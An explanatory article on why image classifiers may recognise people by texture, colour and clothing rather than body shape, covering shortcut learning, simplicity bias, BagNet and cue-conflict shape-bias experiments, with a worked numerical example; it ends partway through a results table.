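# Why image classifiers can rely on texture and clothing rather than human shape, and how this produces recognition failures

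## What a model can use to recognise a person

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog", "bicycle" or "groom", to an image. Engineers train it by running a learning algorithm on a large collection of labelled photographs, rather than by writing rules for each label. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model can be highly accurate on new photographs of the same kind without anyone knowing which visual properties it relies on. These may include the object's outline, a patch of fur, a characteristic colour or the grass in the background.

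The uncertainty matters in practice when classifying people, because their appearance changes from day to day. Suppose a model trained on thousands of photographs of people in ordinary clothes receives a picture of someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume. The costume covers hair, skin, collar and sleeves with one smooth surface, and its tail and huge head obscure most of the human outline. A human viewer will usually still recognise a person, perhaps from the feet or the occasion. The model's output depends on which properties it learned to associate with people and whether any of them are still visible. Waymo (2019), the self-driving car company, published camera footage of people in such costumes on roads in Arizona and wrote that its cars proceed more cautiously when they encounter something so unfamiliar. It did not say whether the cars labelled the costumed figures as people.

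### The cues in a picture of a person

Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. For a standing person, this means a head above shoulders, arms at the sides and two legs below. Local shape means the contours within a small part, such as an ear, a collar or a hand. A model could respond strongly to hands and collars even if its output didn't depend on how they fit together into a body.

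Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay roughly the same across a region, as in fur, knit or camouflage. If one slides a small window over a knitted jumper, the mix of light and dark inside the window hardly changes, whereas over a face it changes at once, from eye to cheek to mouth. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, use a similar definition and note that a picture filled with bottles side by side counts as a texture, even though a single bottle has a shape. By the same reasoning, a dense crowd photographed from far enough away is also a texture.

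Colour is a separate cue. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines it as chromatic information independent of layout and texture. A model can also use a person's surroundings, such as a pavement, an office or a football pitch.

Papers in this literature define "shape" differently. Geirhos and colleagues use "silhouette" only for the bounding contour and "object shape" for all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including inner ones. Burgert and colleagues count both outlines and part-level contours as "shape" but test them separately. These differences can partly explain why two papers disagree about whether a model uses shape.

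Clothing belongs to several of these categories. A shirt supplies colour and texture, and its collar, cuffs and buttons supply local shape. A long coat hides the waist, a robe merges the legs into one column, and an inflatable costume replaces the body's outline. In *Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change*, Yang, Wu and Zheng (2020) describe a method that matches people by their contours instead of their colours. They had to assume that a person changes only into clothes of similar thickness, and they excluded a change from a T-shirt to a down jacket because the jacket would also alter the contour.

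Clothing and shape cues are hard to separate, so a recognition failure may not show which one the model relied on. If a model recognises a man in a blue shirt but not in a red shirt of the same cut, colour is the likely reason. If it fails on the same man in a dinosaur costume, the cause could be that the costume hides his face, his human outline or the fabric of his usual clothes. Even a model that relied entirely on global shape might fail on that picture.

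### Classifiers, detectors and re-identification

An image classifier gives a label to a whole image. Much of the research on texture and shape concerns classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used the 2012 training set, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. When Geirhos and colleagues compared such classifiers with human observers, they grouped the classes into 16 everyday categories, such as airplane, bear, oven and truck, but did not include a "person" category.

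A person detector draws a box around each person in an image, which may contain several people or none. It should detect everyone regardless of dress. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) gives the variety of clothing and body poses as the reason detecting people is particularly difficult.

Person re-identification means finding the same individual in images taken by other cameras or at other times. Every candidate image shows a person, so the general human outline, which helps distinguish people from objects, is of little use. Yang and colleagues found that contour sketches of different people look much alike overall, and that only some local curves distinguish one body from another. A bright jacket singles out its wearer immediately, but only while they are wearing it. According to Yang and colleagues, most re-identification models of the time relied heavily on colour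 and on the assumption that nobody changes clothes between cameras.

A cue that is useless for one of these tasks can thus be decisive for another. Evidence that a re-identification model depends on jackets does not show that a detector misses people in unusual jackets, and a classifier's results on cats and clocks do not settle either question. The tasks are still connected, because engineers often build a detector from a network first trained to classify ImageNet, as Geirhos and colleagues did in one of their experiments. The detector may inherit the classifier's dependence on a cue, and researchers need to test the detector itself to learn whether that dependence remains after further training on bounding boxes.

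### How a convolutional network processes an image

Most of the evidence concerns convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across the image in successive layers. A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers. The computer places it over one corner of the image, multiplies each filter number by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and records the total. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The totals form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge at a certain angle.

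The network that Zeiler and Fergus examined first applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It sets negative responses to zero, then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. This last step, called pooling, shrinks the maps of responses and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes the same sequence as the general plan of such networks. The network has five layers of this sort, then two that combine information from all positions, and a last step that turns the result into a probability for each class. The filters begin as random numbers, and training changes them little by little to reduce the error on the labelled images.

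Each number in a feature map is the output of one unit, and the unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. For a unit in the first layer, this is the area under the filter. Higher units draw on several neighbouring units below them, so their receptive fields are larger. With 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a second-layer unit depends on 5 by 5 pixels and a third-layer unit on 7 by 7. Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster from layer to layer. A unit low in the network can respond to a stretch of knitwear or the edge of a sleeve, but only a unit far up can receive information from a person's head and feet at once.

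Papers also differ in how they use the term "effective receptive field". *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the whole area that could influence a unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses it for the smaller area that has a real effect. Influence across the receptive field approaches a bell curve, strong in the middle and weak towards the edges, so this smaller area is only a fraction of the whole receptive field. A unit whose receptive field covers an entire pedestrian may depend mainly on the middle of the person's coat.

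A vision transformer, the main alternative design, cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so it can combine information from distant parts of a body without a long stack of local filters. Burgert and colleagues mention in passing that earlier researchers attributed transformers' weaker texture bias to this global exchange.

### Two accounts of what the layers compute

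A network with a large receptive field can use global shape, but it may not do so. For years the usual view was that CNNs do. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects small arrangements of edges, a third that may combine these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect objects as combinations of parts. Geirhos and colleagues call this view the shape hypothesis.

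Much of the evidence that successive layers of an image classifier respond to increasingly complex features comes from visualisation. Zeiler and Fergus took a single strong response in a trained network, set all other responses in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse to reconstruct the image structure that had produced it. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole keyboards and whole dogs in various poses. They also slid a grey square over test images to see how the output changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct breed fell sharply, and if a ball remained in view, the top label became "tennis ball".

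These findings support the shape hypothesis less strongly than they first appear to. A dog's face is only one part of the animal, so its importance does not show that the network combines it with legs and a tail into an outline. In the same visualisations, the third layer responded to textures such as mesh, and one map in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the objects. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) also raises a more general weakness: researchers interpret such pictures by eye, which is subjective.

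On the rival account, a CNN adds up local evidence. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network, BagNet, that can only do this. It processes small patches separately, scores each one for every class, and averages the scores over the image, regardless of where the patches lie. Brendel and Bethge remark that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle. Even so, with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet placed the correct label among its five highest-scoring ones for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet test images.

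Some of the image patches that most helped BagNet classify pictures showed parts of people. BagNet identified grooms mainly by the transition from suit to neck, which also appears in pictures of many other classes. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

BagNet proves that ImageNet labels are largely obtainable without global shape. It does not prove that ordinary CNNs obtain them that way, since their receptive fields are far larger. To compare the two, Brendel and Bethge used a property that any purely additive model must have. Let E(x) be the evidence for a class in image x, let x₁, x₂ and so on be copies that each have one patch masked, and let x* be a copy with all of those patches masked together. If distant patches contribute independently, then

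E(x) − E(x*) = [E(x) − E(x₁)] + [E(x) − E(x₂)] + …

Under this equation, the loss from masking all the patches at once equals the sum of the losses from masking each patch separately. For VGG-16, a widely used CNN, the two values were close when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. They differed more for deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks do combine distant parts of an image to some extent.

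Geirhos and colleagues use the term "texture hypothesis" for the view that textures matter more than global shapes, which they came to favour after their experiments. It is narrower than the additive account, because local evidence can also include contours, such as the transition from suit to neck, and local shapes, such as a hand. Burgert and colleagues argue that CNNs depend chiefly on local shape. Their view contradicts the texture hypothesis, but it does not support the older view that CNNs build whole objects from parts.

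### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position each predicted the label, and the network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the experimenters broke the link between position and object. Similarly, a model trained mostly on photographs of cows on grassland can label them correctly by the grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach.

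Clothing becomes a shortcut feature when it is correlated in the training photographs with a label that does not depend on it. A dark suit is a poor basis for the label "person", because many people do not wear one. It is less clear whether the suit is a poor basis for "groom", because many viewers would rely partly on it themselves. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the rule a model is meant to learn is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it. Not every local cue is a shortcut. A bare hand, for example, is good evidence of a person regardless of clothing.

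A model with human-like accuracy does not necessarily work in a human-like way. Test photographs from the same source as the training photographs cannot show which cues a model uses, because outline, fabric and setting still occur together in them. Researchers have therefore had to find or make images that separate these cues. Some give the outline of one object the texture of another, or blur, shuffle and grey out photographs to find which loss reduces a model's accuracy most. For people, the evidence comes from matching individuals after a change of clothes, from labels that vary with dress, and from road tests and reports of failures in use. Researchers can also retrain a model on altered images to check whether it comes to depend on different cues.

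## Why training favours texture and clothing

The usual training objective only rewards a model for reducing error on the training images, whatever cues it uses, so it gives no preference to outline over fabric. Experiments on ImageNet show how accurately models can classify images using surface pattern and small parts. To explain why models learn to rely on such cues even when shape is also available, researchers have mostly used artificial data, in which they can control the strength of every cue.

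### How much small patches reveal

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet, their patch-based network, by replacing most of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter covers a single position, so it does not enlarge the receptive field. The resulting versions were limited to patches of 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side.

Geirhos and colleagues compared the three versions with an ordinary ResNet-50 by top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Accuracy was 70.0 per cent with 9-pixel patches, 80.3 per cent with 17-pixel patches and 86.4 per cent with 33-pixel patches, against 92.9 per cent for the ordinary network. (Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher figures for the two larger sizes.) Guessing would give 0.5 per cent. A 9-pixel patch covers less than 0.2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, enough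 to show a bit of weave or a short edge but not a sleeve. Everything ResNet-50 extracts beyond 33-pixel patches, including any global shape, adds 6.5 percentage points.

Ordinary networks also respond to many of the patches that BagNet uses. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet ranked as most informative, which covered about an eighth of each image. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16 and to 0.37 in the much deeper ResNet-152. Both drops were larger than those from masking squares chosen by any of four standard methods that had access to the tested network itself. The squares may contain contours as well as texture, so the test doesn't show which of the two the networks used.

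Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, discarded position in another way. They passed ImageNet pictures through VGG-19, a CNN trained to recognise objects, and took the feature maps of one layer. For each pair of maps i and j, they multiplied the two responses at every position k and added up the products:

G(i, j) = F(i, 1) F(j, 1) + F(i, 2) F(j, 2) + …

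The total is large when two features tend to occur in the same places, wherever those are in the picture. If one map responds to ribbing and another to dark blue, a large total shows that the picture contains dark blue ribbing, but not whether it is on a chest or a hat. A linear classifier given only these totals from the last pooling layer reached 87.7 per cent top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6 per cent for the complete network.

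Geirhos and colleagues cite this as a sign that texture alone may be enough for ImageNet. It is weaker evidence than BagNet's accuracy, because a unit in the last pooling layer of VGG-19 has a receptive field larger than the whole 224-pixel image. Its response could already encode how a head sits on a pair of shoulders, and the totals would discard only the location of that arrangement. BagNet avoids this problem because it classifies from small patches. But the same patch models do far worse on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the dataset with repainted surfaces, so their success depends on the original photographs.

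### Simplicity bias

A model does not necessarily learn a cue just because it is sufficient, since the training photographs also contain outlines. Many researchers attribute the reliance on texture and clothing to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training procedures to produce simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A colour rule is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a shape rule is more complicated but almost always right.

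Researchers tested the idea on artificial data. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict which of two labels the input had. In a linear feature, one label has positive values and the other has negative values, so a single cut-off separates them. In a slab feature, the two labels alternate in bands along the number line, so five bands require four cut-offs. A feature counts as simpler if it needs fewer cut-offs to separate the labels.

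Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one linear feature and many five-band features, each of which perfectly predicted the label. They then scrambled features by giving each example a value drawn at random from the whole dataset, which removes any connection with the label. Scrambling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the banded features together did not affect it. The result was the same with 249 banded features. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained without the linear one.

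A version with images gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always above cars and ones above trucks. Four common CNNs, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, classified the pictures by the digit alone, and swapping the vehicles had no effect. GoogLeNet distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

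Clothing is a less reliable cue than those digits, so another of their experiments is closer to recognising people. They weakened the linear feature until it predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, and combined it with seven-band features that always predicted it correctly. The networks still relied entirely on the linear feature and scored about 95 per cent on new data, although the seven-band features would have allowed a perfect score. On the training data they scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, so they had evidently fitted most of the exceptions there without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

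Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a network with a single hidden layer and d inputs, of which one is a linear feature, one is a three-band feature and the rest are noise. Training makes the weights on the linear feature larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of d, and the three-band weights barely move from their random starting values.

These results apply less directly to photographs, which do not record a person's coat and outline as separate numbers. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their results extend to real images, and further hypothesise that the misleading cues in real photographs are also the simple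 ones.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single notion of simplicity with two quantities. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The angle between neck and shoulder might be highly predictive of a person but hard to extract, while a large red coat is easy to extract whether or not it predicts anything.

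To vary a feature's availability independently of its reliability, the researchers drew two hidden numbers for each example, one for the "core" feature and one for the "shortcut". They set the probability that a number's sign matched the label at 90 per cent for the core feature and at most 90 per cent for the shortcut. They then multiplied each number by its own scale factor, spread each result over 100 values, and added the two sets of values to form the input. A larger scale factor made a feature more available without making it more reliable.

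A good classifier should use the shortcut to some extent, because it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and counted as bias only how much more the network used the shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the shortcut even though it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear networks and much larger in networks with a nonlinear step, such as setting negative responses to zero.

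For a wide two-layer network with that nonlinear step, they derived an approximate formula for which feature the output is more sensitive to. Let a be the scale of a feature and μ the average of its hidden number among examples of the positive class, which rises with predictivity. The sensitivity to feature 1 exceeds that to feature 2 when

a₁² μ₁² − a₂² μ₂² > 0

so the feature with the larger product of scale and average wins. Predictivities of 90 and 85 per cent correspond to averages of about 1.28 and 1.04. In this idealised setting, the less reliable feature therefore overtakes the other as soon as its scale is about 24 per cent larger.

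In images, area can serve as a kind of scale. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two hidden numbers. When the circle was sufficiently larger, the network favoured it even if the square was more predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. The more often the background matched the type of bird in training, the more errors the network made on birds in the "wrong" setting, and its errors rose far more steeply than an optimal classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced those errors. A smile had a similar effect on photographs of faces with the label "attractive".

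None of these experiments manipulated clothing. But clothing should be highly available if measured by area, because it covers most of a dressed person's visible surface in many photographs.

### A worked example with clothing

In this example with invented numbers, a model labels images as "person" or "not a person", and half of the images show people. It has two inputs. The shape input is weak but always right, with a value of +0.2 for a person and −0.2 otherwise. The clothing input is stronger but right for only 95 per cent of images, where it is +1 for a person and −1 otherwise. The signs are reversed for the other 5 per cent, such as images of someone in a dinosaur costume or a dressed shop mannequin.

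The model is a logistic regression, a simple kind of trained classifier. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. A positive score means "person". The model has no bias term (a constant added to the score), and both weights start at zero.

In the first training step, each weight moves in proportion to the average agreement between its input and the label. For shape this average is 0.2. For clothing it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The weights are therefore in the ratio 0.2 to 0.9, and apart from a common factor the scores are:

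- ordinarily dressed person: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94
- unusually dressed person: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.86

After one step the model is right about 95 per cent of the images and rejects everyone in unusual dress, although the shape input was correct for all of them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar condition for a more general model. It shows that early training strengthens the shortcut faster than the core feature if

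βˢ (2α − 1) > βᶜ

If α is the share of images in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the two β are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, then the left side is 1 × (2 × 0.95 − 1) = 0.9 and the right side is 0.2 in the example.

Further training makes the model rely less on clothing and more on shape. Each image affects the weights in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This probability soon shrinks for ordinary images but stays large for the exceptions, which lower the clothing weight and raise the shape weight. An unusually dressed person gets a positive score once the shape weight is more than five times the clothing weight, which takes roughly 600 steps with a step size of 1. After that, the clothing weight levels off near 1.5 while the shape weight keeps growing. If only one image in a thousand were an exception, the same shift would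 take about 50,000 steps.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some set of weights classifies every training image correctly, logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution. This is the ratio of weights that gives the worst-scored training image the best possible score for a fixed overall size of the weights. The weights approach this ratio very slowly and continue to do so long after the training error has reached zero. In the example, the maximum-margin solution uses shape alone, because any weight on clothing lowers the score of either the exceptions or the ordinary images.

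If clothing is right in 100 per cent of the training images, every image moves the weights in the ratio 0.2 to 1 throughout training, and this ratio is also the maximum-margin solution. After training, a person in unusual dress scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−1) = −0.96. Longer training enlarges both weights and makes the model more confident in its mistake. A rule that used only shape would have fitted the training images equally well, but no image moved the model towards it. Training sets for person re-identification have much the same structure if every individual appears in only one outfit.

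The linear model in the example shows the problem clearly, although Hermann and colleagues found linear networks almost free of bias. The results differ because the classes in their data overlapped, so no set of weights could classify every data point correctly. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, which compensates for scale: doubling an input halves its best weight and leaves the final answers unchanged. When a perfect solution exists, as in the example, training instead tends towards the maximum margin, which does depend on scale.

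### When exceptions do not correct the model

The example overstates how much exceptions help, because its model has only two weights and must raise the weight on shape to classify the costumed people correctly. A large network could instead memorise incidental details of the few costumed people in its training set, such as the folds of one costume or the street behind it, and keep using clothing for everyone else.

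*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) formalises this for maximum-margin classifiers. Fitting a handful of exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting the majority. The maximum-margin solution must keep a substantial weight on the spurious feature if this difference is large enough, but that weight must be small if there are so many exceptions that the difference is negligible. The 95 per cent experiment by Shah and colleagues is consistent with this account, since their networks handled most of the exceptions in training and then failed on new ones.

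*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic result for a linear task in which the stable feature fully determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information. Standard training still produces models that depend more on the shortcut, even without excess adjustable weights, and the paper attributes this to the preference for large margins. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a review, describes the same preference as a reason trained models do well on new data. Both can be true if the preference helps on new data from the same source as the training data but hurts on data from a different source.

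The number of exceptions a model needs to see before it learns a better rule depends partly on how complicated that rule is. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, made up of a rule and the information needed to correct its errors. If we apply this to clothing, "ordinary clothes mean a person" is a short rule with a list of exceptions, while a rule about body shape takes longer to state but needs fewer corrections. As the dataset grows, so does the list of exceptions, until the body-shape rule gives the shorter total description. If the photographs contain no exceptions, adding more of them will never produce this change. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly artificial benchmark. They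 also describe conditions in which less data is better because it keeps a model from learning complex but unreliable cues from the surroundings.

Recent theoretical results conflict on how the optimiser, the procedure that computes each training step, affects reliance on shortcuts. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), features that account for more of the variation in the data have an early advantage, and training on the whole dataset at every step then favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. But Shah and colleagues trained with random batches and found that their models depended entirely on the simplest feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also gives a proof that training with random batches prioritises the shortcut in one specific model.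 The randomness in ordinary training therefore can't be relied on to prevent shortcut learning.

### Whether texture is the easier cue

According to all of these theories, training favours cues that are strong, simple or easy to extract. They predict a texture bias only if texture is such a cue, and the evidence for that is mixed. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested how well a classifier could read off an object's colour, shape and texture from the responses of untrained networks, whose filters were still random. Colour was the easiest to read off, then shape, then texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that CNNs learn to classify ambiguous images by shape at least as easily as by texture. It traces part of the texture bias to training choices such as random cropping, which can cut off an outline while leaving the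 surface pattern intact.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, argue that it does not matter in itself whether a cue is a shape, a texture or a colour. They drew ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four colours), marked each class with a pair of them, and trained ResNet-18 networks on these images. They then tested the networks on images that combined features from different classes. The networks tended to classify by whichever feature covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed, and when all features were the same size, they found no preference for any type. A feature also had less influence when its colour varied more from image to image, when it resembled a feature of another class, or when it was missing from some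 images of its own class.

If the same holds for photographs, how much clothing matters should depend on the task. Clothing varies widely in colour and pattern across a large collection of people, so any single garment should be a weaker sign of "person". Collars, cuffs and the transition from cloth to skin vary less, and a person detector might depend on those instead. In re-identification, one individual's jacket looks much the same in every training image from the same day and covers a large area, so its consistency and size should both favour it as a cue. These predictions come from drawings of circles and stripes and need to be tested on pictures of people.

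Theory also cannot establish which cue a particular trained model uses. Applying the formula of Hermann and colleagues to a pedestrian would require knowing how predictive and how available the coat, collar and outline are in the training photographs. A cue's availability is also not fixed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a higher availability for the same shortcut when it correlated more strongly with the label. The model's reliance on a cue can also change with the length of training. In the worked example with 5 per cent exceptions, the same model trained on the same images rejects an unusually dressed person after one step and accepts that person after a thousand.

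## Experiments that set shape against texture

Shape and texture occur together in ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues separated them by making images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" has relied on texture. These cue-conflict images are used to calculate a score called shape bias, which has become the usual way to compare networks with people. Later papers criticize the images, the score and the way the human observers gave their answers, and some of these objections are strong enough to reverse the result for a particular network.

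### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues began with simpler tests, in which they turned photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. Four CNNs recognised these much less often than people did. But the networks had been trained on photographs and never on line drawings, so the unfamiliar style could explain the poor results as easily as the missing texture could. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs but had contradictory shape and texture cues.

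The researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Manufactured objects rarely have such a distinctive surface, so their texture images often showed many copies of the object side by side. All four networks had to classify every source image correctly, and the researchers replaced any image that failed. Otherwise, a network might not answer "clock" to a clock texture because it had never recognised that texture.

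Geirhos and colleagues then combined the objects with the textures using style transfer, which merges two pictures by repeatedly adjusting the pixels of a new one. The adjustments bring a CNN's feature maps for the new picture closer to its feature maps for the object photograph, which keeps the contours in place. They also bring the totals G(i, j), which record the features that occur together regardless of position, closer to those of the texture image. Of the 7,680 possible combinations of 160 objects and 48 textures, the researchers made 1,280, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded the 80 images in which the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, and analysed the other 1,200.

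One of the images combines the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1 per cent. Its top three labels for the merged image were Indian elephant (63.9 per cent), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4 per cent) and black swan (9.6 per cent).

Ten people took the same test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. This made the comparison fairer, because the networks process an image in a single pass. The observers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked which object they saw, stated that no answer was right or wrong, and did not mention shape or texture. A network's output of "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

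Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

The score is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Human observers scored 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent, so every network gave more texture answers than shape answers. Deeper, wider and more compact CNNs gave similar results, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. Architecture alone does not determine the score, since ResNet-50 reached 81 per cent after training on Stylized-ImageNet.

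Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. The group told to ignore shape still gave many shape answers, which Geirhos and colleagues take to mean that people find shape very hard to ignore.

None of the 16 categories is "person", so the experiment did not test clothing against human shape. Elephant skin is also nearly unique to elephants, whereas knitwear appears on people, shop shelves and sofas. We therefore cannot infer from the scores how strongly a network would rely on a coat rather than the shape of the person wearing it.

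### Scores of later models

Researchers have since tested many newer models on the same images. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that they can answer questions about pictures. In a multiple-choice test, each model chose one of 16 categories for each image. In a separate test, it wrote a short description, which the researchers matched to the nearest category. Shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent in the multiple-choice test. Most models had a similar shape bias in the description test, but the lowest score was 38.2 per cent.

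Much of the difference from ResNet-50 was already present in the encoders. Many of the models used a version of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions, and the version that Gavrikov and colleagues took as their reference scored about 60 per cent by itself. That version is a vision transformer. They cite earlier findings indicating that vision transformers favour shape more than CNNs do even without captions, and that training with captions raises the shape bias of transformers but not of CNNs. CLIP differs from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in architecture, training data and training task, so comparing their scores cannot show which of these caused the difference.

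Adding the language model changed the encoder's shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. In the few models whose confidence the researchers could inspect, a single answer received almost all of it. In one of these, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two leading answers named both the shape and the texture for only 17.7 per cent of images. The wording of the question also affected shape bias. Prompts found by an automated search moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent, with little change in how often it named either the shape or the texture. Gavrikov and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment, in which people's shape bias fell from 96 to roughly 70 per cent when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

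In 2024, the only models reported to have reached the human level of shape bias were classifiers built from image generators, which Jaini and colleagues had tested. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines networks that learn to classify and generate images at the same time. It also finds that generative models lean more towards shape, but the results differ widely between object categories. A purely generative version behaved erratically because its classification layer still had random weights.

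A CNN can reach a similar score through training alone. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved over time to imitate human visual development. Its shape bias rose from 34 to 90 per cent, the highest of any model they tested, including large vision-language models. They describe 20 to 40 per cent as typical of neural networks whatever their architecture or training data, which is hard to reconcile with the 60 per cent that Gavrikov and colleagues report for CLIP.

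*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training also shifts models towards shape. Its conflict images come from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other papers. The commercial systems in these papers, such as GPT-4V and GPT-4o, are older than those now in use, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

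### Texture in the background

When style transfer gives a cat elephant skin, it also fills the background with elephant skin, so the texture covers the whole image while the cat's outline occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff had found in their artificial images that networks tend to follow the cue with more pixels, and they suspected that this imbalance produced much of the texture bias. They took an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and altered only the test images.

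The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. Multiplying them gives the last two, which are the percentages of all images that the network classified by shape and by texture.

| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
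| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
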